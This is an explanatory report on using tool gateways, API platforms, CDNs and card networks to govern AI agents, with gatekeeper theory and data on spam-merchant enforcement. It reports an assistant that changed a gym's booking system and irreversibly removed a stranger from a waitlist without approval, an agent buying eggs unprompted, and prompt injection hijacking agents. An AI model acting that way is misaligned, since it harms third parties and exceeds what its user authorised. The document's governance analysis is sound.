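# Tool gateways, API platforms and payment processors as means of governing AI agents

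## What stands between an AI agent and the outside world

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. It may search a database, send an email, edit a file or pay a bill. Much of the software it operates belongs to companies that neither made the agent nor chose to deal with it. An agent that books a hotel room, for instance, goes through a reservation company's computers, often through a firm that screens visitors to the hotel's website, and then through the banks and card companies that move the money. These firms are intermediaries, which others must go through to reach each other and which can therefore monitor or block what passes. Card companies and network firms have long used this position to enforce rules on merchants and websites. It is an open question in AI governance whether they, and the newer relays that companies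 have built for agents, could also enforce rules on AI agents.

### Agents, tools and tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. Someone who asks it to arrange a trip gets a list of steps and must then open the calendar, compare fares and type in the card number. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands.

A tool is a piece of software that a model can run by writing a request in an agreed form, known as a tool call. The model writes out the tool's name and the values the tool needs. An ordinary program around the model reads this, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then writes its next request. An agent is this loop, running until the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies in the United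 States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also lists outside data, memory, planning and privileges as parts of an agent. Privileges are the permissions the agent holds on other systems. They matter a good deal for governance because an agent cannot pay from a bank account if the program around the model has no credentials for that account, whatever the model writes.

Many tools are a thin layer over an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. For example, a program can use an airline's API to get the flights listed on the airline's website as structured data. A company that opens its service to outside software through an API, and sets the terms of use, runs an API platform.

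Most agents now find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The maintainers' announcement of the current version reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The figure shows how widely developers have adopted the standard, but it is a poor guide to how many agents are in use because it counts developers' machines fetching code.

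In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application the user sees. Inside it, a client handles the connection to each server, a program offering one or more tools. Under the architecture in the MCP documentation, the host keeps the full conversation and a server receives only what it needs for its own tools. This protects the user's privacy, but whoever runs the server has to judge a call without knowing what the user asked for.

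A tool gateway is a relay between AI agents and their tools that can list, filter, log and refuse tool calls. A tool call is a short message. In the maintainers' example, a search for the word "otters", the message gives the method (call a tool), the tool's name (search), the search term, and the name and version of the program that sent it. Since the July 2026 release, the method and the tool's name also travel in headers, the lines at the top of a web message, so a gateway can sort or refuse calls without opening the rest. However, the tool's name is the same whether the search is for otters or for a stranger's home address, and the sending program fills in its own name, so it could give a false one.

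The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves enforcement to others. Under its current rules for tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a model may find and call tools automatically, and a human "should" always be able to deny a call. In standards language, "should" is a recommendation, which a developer may ignore. The NSA points out that, according to the protocol's own documentation, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

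### One flight, from the request to the ticket

On 12 November 2026 four companies announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. They were Booked AI, which made the agent; Travelport, which connects airlines to ticket sellers; Basis Theory, which stores card details; and Mastercard. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the sequence. This was a demonstration with no public launch afterwards, and the companies did not name the airline or the fare. It is still a useful example because it involved most of the parties that could have refused the transaction.

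The traveller types a request in a chat window, and the model has to turn it into an exact tool call, with a city and a date. Travelport's chief technology officer told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that an agent asked for New York cannot substitute Philadelphia. The client then sends the call. A company that runs a tool gateway would place it here, before any outside system, and could check the call against a list of permitted tools.

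The API platform comes next. Travelport launched its current platform in June and, according to its announcement of its work with Anthropic, put an MCP layer on top of the booking functions (Travelport, 2026). This layer turns an agent's tool calls into ordinary booking requests. In the demonstration, the platform returned live offers from a large airline, but nothing had been booked yet. An executive at Cognizant, the consultancy that presented the series Mills was writing in, distinguished the AI, which can "reason and recommend", from the system of record, which "has to commit". The system of record is the database whose entry counts as the booking, and it belongs to someone other than the agent's owner.

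Before the payment, the traveller saw the flight and fare in the chat and approved both. The agent never received the card number, which stayed in Basis Theory's vault. The payment used a token instead, a stand-in that the card network can link back to the card. Mastercard's system tied the traveller's approval to the transaction. This is close to what the payments industry calls a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The payment would have stopped if the booking had differed from what the traveller approved, and any later purchase would have needed fresh approval.

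The airline remained the merchant throughout. In an ordinary card payment, the merchant sends a request to its acquirer, the bank or processor that gives it access to a card network and answers for the merchant's conduct. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which passes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, to approve or decline. Once the payment cleared, Travelport's and the airline's systems completed the booking and issued the ticket.

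An agent can also book a seat by opening the airline's website in a browser, reading the page and pressing the buttons, as a person would. Its requests then usually reach a content delivery network (CDN) before they reach the airline. A CDN is a company that relays traffic to websites, speeds it up and screens it for attacks and bots. Bain's *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* tested agents on airline websites and found that puzzles meant to tell people from programs, two-factor logins and expired sessions frequently stopped the booking. Airlines had put up those barriers against older kinds of bots, so they blocked the AI agents without anyone intending it. Online travel agencies handled the agents best.

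### What each intermediary can see and do

The two roads pass different companies, and those companies see different slices of the same purchase.

| Intermediary | Who runs it | What the operator can see | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The company that deploys the agent, or a supplier it hires | Every tool call sent through it, with the values and the reply | Log calls; limit their number; ask a person to approve; refuse a call; revoke the agent's credentials |
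| MCP server | The company behind the tool, or any developer who publishes one | Calls to its own tools, without the rest of the conversation | Log; limit; ask the user to confirm in mid-call; refuse; revoke access |
| API platform | The company whose data or service the agent wants | The developer's account, each request and the account's history | Log; cap requests; ask for registration or proof of identity; refuse; revoke the account's key |
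| CDN | A network company working for the website | Network address, headers, pages requested, and patterns across many sites | Log; slow traffic down; ask for a solved puzzle or a signature; block; strike a bot off the admitted list |
| Acquirer | A bank or payment processor working for the merchant | The merchant, the amount, the card or token, and later disputes | Log; cap a merchant's volume; ask the merchant for documents; refuse payments; close the merchant's account |
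| Card network | A company such as Visa or Mastercard | The merchant, the amount, the token and, in newer schemes, a sign that an agent is paying | Log; limit a token's use; ask for proof of the cardholder's consent; refuse; cancel the token |
| Issuer | The customer's bank | The customer's account and spending history | Log; set spending limits; ask the customer to confirm; decline; block the card |

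An intermediary's power to revoke access depends on whom it has a contract with. A developer needs an account to use an API platform, and the platform can close that account. A CDN's customer is the website, so the CDN can block an agent but has no agent account to close, and the same agent may return an hour later from another address. Card networks deal with banks, and reach merchants and buyers through them.

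Some of the signals in the table are new. Mastercard, reporting on agents' purchases in Latin America and the Caribbean in March 2026, stressed that the parties to each payment could tell that an AI agent had made it. When an agent types a saved card number into a checkout page, the payment carries no such signal. Some of the powers are also recent. Under the July version of MCP, a server can answer a call by asking for more input, such as a user's confirmation, and the client then resends the call with the answer. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, planned to use this before a tool deletes data or creates a project that costs money.

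Nobody in the table routinely sees the whole conversation. The host application does, and so does a company that runs the model on its own machines. Everyone else must judge an action by how it looks from outside, and a harmful action can look normal. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent with valid permissions carried out every step. A bank asked to make those payments would have received correctly formed instructions from a customer in good standing.

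### One's own agents and other people's

A company can use gateways and permissions to control agents it has deployed itself, or an outside company can use them to enforce rules on somebody else's agents. People who write about "governing agents" often conflate these two quite different uses.

Most official advice concerns a company's own agents. The NSA tells organisations to put a filtering relay on outgoing connections and to log every tool call with its values and the identities involved, but warns that security relays built for MCP are still immature. *Business-travel payments provide an early test for agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026), an American Banker report, describes a commercial setting for such controls. A corporate travel firm uses Claude to help employees search for trips, book them and keep to their employer's travel policy. The employer wants the policy followed, and the travel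 firm can build the agent around it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates two decisions such a firm has to make. One is what data the agent may reach. The other is what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take, all checked at the moment of action.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travelers. It cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that United is restricting personal agents both on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators, which leaves those sellers to enforce United's rule. Two days after the ban, OpenAI released a wallet that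 lets its agents pay with a token from the payment network once the user has approved the purchase. United had not said whether its ban covers OpenAI's agent. A card network may therefore be ready to process a payment that the merchant does not want.

People and businesses affected by an agent also have reasons to want a say in how it is governed. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. Neither the gym nor the customer who lost a place had any part in setting up the assistant. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a paper on shared technical systems outside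 the agent, argues that aligning an agent with its user's wishes does not assure other parties that a human will answer for it when the user orders something illegal. It therefore proposes systems that tie actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from the legal side, arguing that rules written by the deploying organisation alone may settle what an agent can reach but leave open under whose authority it acts.

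A filter that works well inside a cooperative company is weak evidence that an outside intermediary, such as a bank or an API platform, could restrain an uncooperative company. An agent's owner can route every call through one gateway, read the user's instructions and rewrite the agent if the gateway keeps refusing its calls. An owner who means harm can leave the gateway out. A bank or platform can still refuse that owner's agent, but it knows less about what it is refusing, and the agent may find another bank or platform.

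### The question and the evidence

The harder question for public policy is whether the companies that run gateways, API platforms, CDNs and payment networks could stop a useful share of the harm done by other people's agents, without more wrongful refusals or private power than the public would accept.

The evidence on this is very uneven. Economic and legal theory identifies the conditions under which a third party can enforce a rule better than the state can, but not whether agents meet them. Past campaigns by card networks and CDNs provide measured outcomes, including how quickly the targets found another route, but those targets were merchants and websites rather than AI agents. The law determines who must refuse service, who may, and who is liable for refusing wrongly. Experiments with tool gateways can measure how many harmful calls a filter catches when every call goes through it.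 Systems already in service show what firms are willing to build, though the figures on them often come from the firms themselves. Counts of agent traffic are evidence of how much of what agents do goes through a checkpoint at all, which the gateway experiments don't test.

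## When enforcing rules through intermediaries works in theory

An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraud without catching the client who planned it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Gatekeeper enforcement is the wider practice of making a third party prevent misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs, whether the pressure comes from a court, a regulator or a contract.

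Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions by which Kraakman judged whether the law should compel it:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
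- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more strained. The gatekeepers in the 1986 article were mainly lawyers and accountants, who know a client's business well. Kraakman called a gatekeeper in this kind of long relationship a chaperone, and one who turns people away based on a simple test a bouncer. A company that runs a tool gateway for its own agents can be a chaperone, while a CDN or card network dealing with a stranger's agent is much closer to a bouncer.

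### Where penalties on the wrongdoer fall short

Making a third party responsible for wrongdoing burdens honest customers, so it has to work better than punishing only the person at fault. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where, combined with individual and company liability, it deters wrongdoing more efficiently than the alternatives. This is hard to establish because many conditions must hold at once.

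It is not always clear whom to punish when an AI agent causes harm. Some users who mean harm are hard to find, and others cause it unintentionally, like the gym customer whose assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list. Two recent law articles disagree about how well existing arrangements can handle such cases. Both start from agency law, the law on people who act for others, in which the person who delegates is the principal and the person who acts is the agent.

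*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which tactics are acceptable, whether the agent may delegate work to other agents, or how often it must report back. Those who delegate work have traditionally handled such gaps by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and punishing breaches, and Kolt argues that all three work badly on software. Bonuses and fines do not by default motivate an AI agent, and building in a concern for money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Rewards also cannot fix the many failures that come from incompetence at an unfamiliar task. AI agents work too fast for people to monitor, and AI systems brought in to monitor them have the same weaknesses as the agents. Shutting an agent down can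 be expensive once a business depends on it.

Under existing agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt would instead place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm and has the resources to remedy it. Kolt also calls for agents that serve interests beyond those of a single user, and for identifiers, logs and real-time monitoring that make agents' activity visible.

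Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think the better answers lie in software engineering. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then ask what computer science can do about each. An AI agent reaches other companies' systems largely through APIs, which limit what it can do. Online retail, worth more than $1 trillion in the United States, already verifies transactions at a distance and copes with bots. Desai and Riedl also rely on training models to avoid harmful actions, and would extend this training to cover the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. They oppose treating software as a legal agent because that could shield companies from liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, the airline similarly argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal rejected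 the argument.

Part of Desai and Riedl's case is that API platforms already restrain agents while protecting their own business. This is convincing for one fear they discuss, that an agent orders a thousand pizzas by mistake, because the pizza chain has good reason to query the order. It is less convincing when the harm falls on someone who does not own the system. In one of their hypothetical cases, a person hostile to the US government has an agent write 200,000 false posts about two politicians and release them over two weeks, so that they seem to come from many people. Each post could be a valid request to the platform. Model training might stop the campaign, but a determined user can look for a model without that training.

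Kraakman's condition about deterrence therefore holds for some harms and not others. Courts can order a known company such as Air Canada to pay for its software's mistakes, but they can do little about an anonymous user in another country. An intermediary's refusal of service would help most against that kind of user.

### What firms will do unprompted

Firms don't need to be compelled to do what they would do anyway. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan suggests that whether companies will build a protective system for agents without government help depends on who benefits from it.

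Users prefer agents they can control, so developers have a commercial reason to offer spending limits, previews of what an agent is about to do, undo functions and warnings about unauthorised actions. The safeguards in the flight booking of November 2026, for example, make a traveller more willing to let an agent pay. Websites and platforms want customers but not spam, so they have reason to block malicious agents and admit those that come to buy. Developers also gain if their agents can deal with other companies' agents, which requires common protocols and some way to judge reputation.

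Customer demand is less likely to produce protection against systemic risk, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the whole system. Chan gives the example of several businesses that manage their stock with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker plants a prompt injection on a supplier's website, meaning text that makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions when it reads the page. The same text could hijack the agents at all the businesses. Firms could limit such damage by pooling anonymised data on their agents' actions, which might reveal a failure too spread out for any one firm to notice, but competitors may be reluctant to share data. Firms could also agree on circuit breakers, which temporarily restrict agents in an emergency.

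Finance had the same gap until crises prompted action. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock trading after the 1987 crash, and the US created a body to monitor risks across its financial system after the 2008 crisis. Chan nevertheless recommends little government action for now beyond monitoring. The one clear exception is providing access to the systems that verify official identity documents, which only governments can do. The analysis assumes that companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, though Chan acknowledges that large ones may be slow to do so.

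Even the favourable incentives have limits. An AI company might set default spending caps too high, for instance, because it gains when agents spend more. More broadly, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that online platforms can have a financial incentive to allow bad actors. A payment processor that charges a fee on every sale also earns money from fraudulent sales, at least until customers dispute them. The condition about missing incentives is therefore clearest where the harm falls on strangers or on everyone at once.

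A legal duty may not be enough to motivate intermediaries to enforce rules. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a 2006 article on US immigration enforcement, describes a chronic failure to enlist employers as gatekeepers. The skills that let gatekeepers spot wrongdoing also help them evade their duties and hide the evasion from the authorities. The article proposes paying or otherwise encouraging private parties, including victims and informants, to monitor the gatekeepers. People harmed by an AI agent would often struggle to do this because they may not know which intermediaries its requests passed through.

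### Hubs and the ways around them

An intermediary's refusal to serve a wrongdoer achieves little if the wrongdoer can easily switch to another. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers the best-known account of when switching is difficult. It describes a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties. A few nodes often end up with far more ties than the rest and become hubs. Newcomers join where others already are because the service is more useful there. Operators save money by sending traffic through central points, and the firms at those points learn more than their rivals. Once hubs have formed, leaving is hard for anyone who cannot persuade many others to leave too.

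Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telex and did not plan to create a foreign policy tool.

Farrell and Newman argue that authority over a hub gives a government two powers. The panopticon effect is the power to watch others' use of the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise that use. The United States has used SWIFT for both. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, intelligence from SWIFT helped the United States target organisations funding terrorism after the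 attacks of September 2001. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

A government can enforce rules through a hub only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could gather enormous amounts of information from internet companies on its territory but, unlike with banks, lacked the institutions to make them exclude others. Similarly, an intermediary well placed to observe harmful activity by AI agents may have no legal duty to refuse it, and no authority to rely on if it does.

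The theory fits some of the intermediaries that agents use much better than others. Farrell and Newman name Visa and Mastercard among the crucial hubs of global finance. But anyone may use MCP, and no single company relays all the calls. An agent's owner can connect it to another MCP server or write one. An API platform is a chokepoint only for what it alone can offer. An airline can keep agents from booking its seats, for example, but it has no influence over an agent that sends fraudulent emails.

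Hubs can also lose their position. Farrell and Newman note that international oil markets have no single point of control, and that countries facing exclusion start to build alternatives. After the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from global supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Software can change much faster than a chip industry. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing programs eliminated the central websites and services that courts could blame and shut down, and predicts that pressure will move to the programs' developers. Agent developers could likewise design around an intermediary that refuses too much, although they would lose its benefits.

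### Denton's case for using payments

Peter Denton, who works on payment operations at the Bank of England, applied the theory of hubs to AI agents in a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* The blog carries staff members' personal views and does not set out policy.

Governments can regulate access to the computing power used to train AI models because they can detect, measure and withhold it, and because few companies supply the chips. Such control has less effect once a model exists, because users can still make it far more capable with better prompts or tools, a process the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Denton regards money as one of the most powerful tools an agent could have. With it, the agent could hire people for tasks it cannot do, rent computers to copy itself onto, or buy advertising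 to influence opinion.

Payments also share the features that make chips a convenient control point. Authorities can count them, and most go through a limited number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. These firms already have legal duties to identify customers and to look for money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Denton does not expect perfect enforcement and thinks that enough friction in the main networks would do. He suggests five possible rules:

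1. Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Firms would manage more tightly the APIs through which agents reach financial services.
3. Agents' wallets would have limits on their purpose, or on the number or value of payments.
4. Unusual payments started by an agent would trigger a flag and go to someone more senior for review.
5. Authorities would have powers ready in advance to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

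People would keep their freedom over their own money while agents worked under these additional rules. Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling" because authorities grant agents a capability that they can later take away. The authorities could also relax the rules if the fears behind them turned out to be exaggerated. Denton suggests that central banks might handle threats to financial stability and consumer regulators might run the register, or that a new authority could do both.

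This reversibility is an advantage over rules that are hard to undo, but it applies only to the agent's access, not to what the agent has already bought. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. Revoking the agent's access afterwards would not have recovered the money. Nor would revoking access recover computing time an agent has already used or undo its hiring of a person.

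Many harmful acts need no new payment, which also weakens the claim that an agent without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. The 200,000 false posts in Desai and Riedl's example could come from free accounts, and the owner of a malicious agent can pay for its computers with an ordinary card before it starts. Registration would also not cover an agent that pays with its owner's saved card number, and enforcing caps on wallets would require a way to detect when one owner has fifty wallets.

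Agents could hold cryptocurrency under a pseudonym outside the banks, but Denton argues that the businesses that exchange it for ordinary money would remain chokepoints, because most work and supplies still cost ordinary money. He adds that even decentralised systems tend to develop hubs, such as exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency.

The first reply holds as long as sellers want ordinary money. It weakens as more sellers of computing power or labour accept tokens and spend them without converting them. The second relies on a tendency that has exceptions, as file-sharing showed. Farrell and Newman, whose work Denton cites, thought that a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to need no central authority, could make chokepoints in finance less effective. Denton accepts that such systems may require new methods of control. His proposal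 is strongest for agents that make ordinary purchases through ordinary firms, and most of those firms' customers would rather stay than move to cryptocurrency to avoid a spending cap.

### How much harm a checkpoint could stop

A simple formula makes it easier to compare these arguments:

**share of harm prevented = coverage × detection × (1 − substitution)**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that pass through the intermediary. Detection is the share of those actions it recognises and refuses. Substitution is the share of refused actions that later succeed by another route. Kraakman's reliability requirement mostly concerns coverage and substitution, while the reasonable-cost condition concerns detection.

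Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions. Coverage is 0.8, so 800 reach the intermediary. Detection is 0.9, so it refuses 720 of them. Substitution is 0.5, so 360 of the refused actions succeed elsewhere. The intermediary has prevented the other 360, or 36%:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

A filter that catches nine out of ten harmful calls thus prevents just over a third of the harm. Of the 640 harmful actions that still succeed, only 80 passed through the filter. Another 200 never reached it, and 360 were refused but then succeeded by another route. The next table changes one of the invented numbers at a time.

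| Case | Coverage | Detection | Substitution | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Perfect detection | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Full coverage | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Half the substitution | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

In this case a perfect filter would gain four percentage points, while halving substitution would gain eighteen. Measured figures for substitution and coverage could change this ranking.

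The formula also assumes that all harmful actions are equally damaging and equally likely to succeed by another route after a refusal. Skilled attackers probably do more damage and are better at getting round refusals. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions come from skilled attackers and each does ten times the damage of any other action. Coverage and detection stay the same, but skilled attackers get round 95% of refusals and everyone else 45%, which still averages 50%. The intermediary still prevents 360 actions, but only about four of them are by skilled attackers, so it prevents about 21% of the damage instead of 36%.

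Other omissions push the result in different directions. The three numbers can affect one another, because a stricter filter gives people a reason to avoid the intermediary from the start, which lowers coverage. But the formula also leaves out people who never try because they expect a refusal, as well as delay, which can matter a great deal if it gives a bank or a victim time to react.

### False alarms and who pays for them

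Intermediaries can improve detection by learning more about the parties they serve. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators require some firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. An API platform could include such a right in its agreement with developers, but a CDN usually has no agreement with an agent's owner.

Whatever the method, harmful calls are likely to be rare, so most of the calls that even a good filter refuses will be harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intermediary handles a million tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

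The filter correctly refuses 90 harmful calls and misses 10. There are 999,900 harmless calls, and 1% of them is 9,999. The intermediary therefore refuses 10,089 calls, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends so heavily on how common the harmful calls were to begin with. In general:

**share of refusals that are correct = (detection × base rate) ÷ (detection × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))**

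Catching more of the harmful calls would barely help here, because a filter that caught all 100 would still make the 9,999 false refusals. For half of its refusals to be correct, the original filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000. An intermediary could instead apply the filter only where harm is more common, such as to large payments to new recipients. If 10,000 calls in a million were harmful, the same filter would make 9,000 correct refusals and 9,900 false ones. An intermediary could also send flagged calls to a human reviewer instead of refusing them at once, but at two minutes a call, it would take about 336 hours to review all 10,089 and find the 90 harmful ones.

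The law can make this worse if it penalises intermediaries only for the harm they miss. Suppose each harmful call does $1,000 of damage, and the intermediary must pay for that damage if it lets the call through. The intermediary earns 10 cents on each call, and a harmless call is worth $20 to the user. A flagged call has slightly less than a 1% chance of being harmful, so the expected liability for allowing it is about $8.92. A sensible firm would not take that risk for 10 cents, so it would refuse every flagged call. This would prevent $90,000 of damage but cost honest users almost $200,000, and the firm would bear very little of that loss.

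The refusals would be worthwhile if each harmful call did $10,000 of damage. But the firm would refuse either way, because it compares its liability with its own fee and ignores what the call is worth to the user. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability, which applies whether or not the firm was careless, would make online gatekeepers too cautious. Liability can also discourage a firm from screening at all. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because it screened its users' messages, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive.

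Spier and Van Loo argue that the view that liability must have such chilling effects relies on outdated economics, and that platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Automation does make it cheaper to inspect a million calls, and a better system may raise fewer false alarms. Their point about platforms that profit from bad actors is also a strong reason not to remove liability altogether. But neither point gives the intermediary a reason to care about a user whose harmless call it refuses, though competition may if that user can easily switch. If the firm in the example also owed honest users $20 for each wrongful refusal, refusing a flagged call would cost it about $19.80 on average, compared with $8.92 for letting it through. The firm would then have reason to look for a cheaper check, such as asking the user to confirm.

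## What happened when card networks enforced rules

A refusal by one bank achieves little if the merchant can quickly open an account at another. Between 2010 and 2012, computer scientists measured how hard it was for merchants to switch banks. They bought goods from shops advertised in spam, identified which banks took the payments, and tracked what happened when the owners of the copied brands complained to the card networks. Banks and card networks have used the same powers against a publisher, gambling sites and sellers of legal pornography, and those cases are much more disputed.

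### From the rulebook to the shop

Because Visa and Mastercard have contracts with banks, not with shops, their rules reach a shop through its acquirer, in roughly five steps:

1. The network writes a rulebook that binds every bank it admits, and acquirers pass the rules on in their contracts with merchants. The rules go beyond the law. Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions* quotes a Mastercard rule against sales that "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation".
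2. Before opening an account, the acquirer checks who owns the business and what it sells, and assigns a category code, such as 5912 for drug stores. It also searches MATCH, Mastercard's shared list of merchants whose accounts other acquirers have closed for fraud and similar reasons.
3. Once the shop is trading, the acquirer and the network count its chargebacks, the payments that customers dispute and get back. They also receive complaints about what the shop sells.
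4. If the network finds a breach, it tells the acquirer to fix it and can fine the acquirer, with larger fines for repeated breaches. The acquirer usually recovers the money from the merchant.
5. The acquirer closes the account and adds the merchant to the shared list. A bank that keeps breaking the rules can lose the right to sign up merchants at all.

Acquiring banks must repay customers if a merchant disappears, so they charge high-risk merchants more and hold back some of their revenue. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a high-risk merchant, such as an online pharmacy, might pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a pharmacy selling $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held at any time, and could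 lose all of it if the bank closed the account for illegal sales.

Several other firms may stand between the bank and the shop, such as a payment processor that handles the transactions and an independent sales organisation that recruits merchants for the bank. Each has its own contract with the next firm down the line and its own reasons to be cautious, so a shop may lose its account without hearing from the network whose rule it broke.

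### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and sorted the shops behind them by the business that ran them. Most of these businesses were affiliate programs, which run the shops, take the payments and pay spammers a commission. The researchers then tried to buy something from each of the main sellers. Of 120 attempted purchases, a bank authorised 76, and the researchers' card issuer supplied records showing which acquirer handled each one.

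Only 13 banks appeared in those records. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software in the study. This figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each shop, not by the shop's sales, and is based on the assumption that a seller used the same bank for all its shops. The purchases supported that assumption, with two small exceptions.

A merchant account was much harder to replace than the rest of a spammer's business. A spammer could buy web addresses in bulk for under $1 each and choose among thousands of hosting companies, but a merchant account took days or weeks to set up. Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone who would provide a working account in less than five days, even among middlemen who specialise in risky clients. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but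 only one bank appeared that had not been in the original set.

The researchers proposed that American issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the listed banks. A few test purchases could keep such a list updated faster than sellers could find new banks, a rare advantage for people trying to stop spam. But the study measured how concentrated the banking was and did not test what would happen if someone acted on that concentration.

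### What complaints to the networks achieved

By late 2011, brand owners, payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property had agreed on a faster complaints procedure. A brand owner buys something from a suspect shop, and the card network uses the payment record to identify the shop's acquirer. The network then asks the acquirer to act, and the acquirer faces fines if it does not. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011, for example by requiring acquirers to have $100 million in equity capital to sign up new high-risk online merchants.

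McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed 25 sellers of drugs and 15 of counterfeit software for over two years. They attempted 676 purchases, all with Visa cards, and completed 429. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, showing which accounts brand owners had targeted and when. In all but a few cases, the account stopped appearing within 30 days of the complaint.

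The seller behind the account usually carried on. This table shows what the researchers found when they next bought from a seller whose account had gone out of use:

| What happened next | Accounts with a complaint (48) | Accounts without one (185) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| The seller used an account at a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
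| No later purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

A complaint therefore made a seller much more likely to change banks but hardly more likely to stop taking cards. After a complaint, sellers replaced 38 of 48 accounts, or 79%. They probably recovered a smaller share of their sales, because they lost orders while switching and some customers did not come back.

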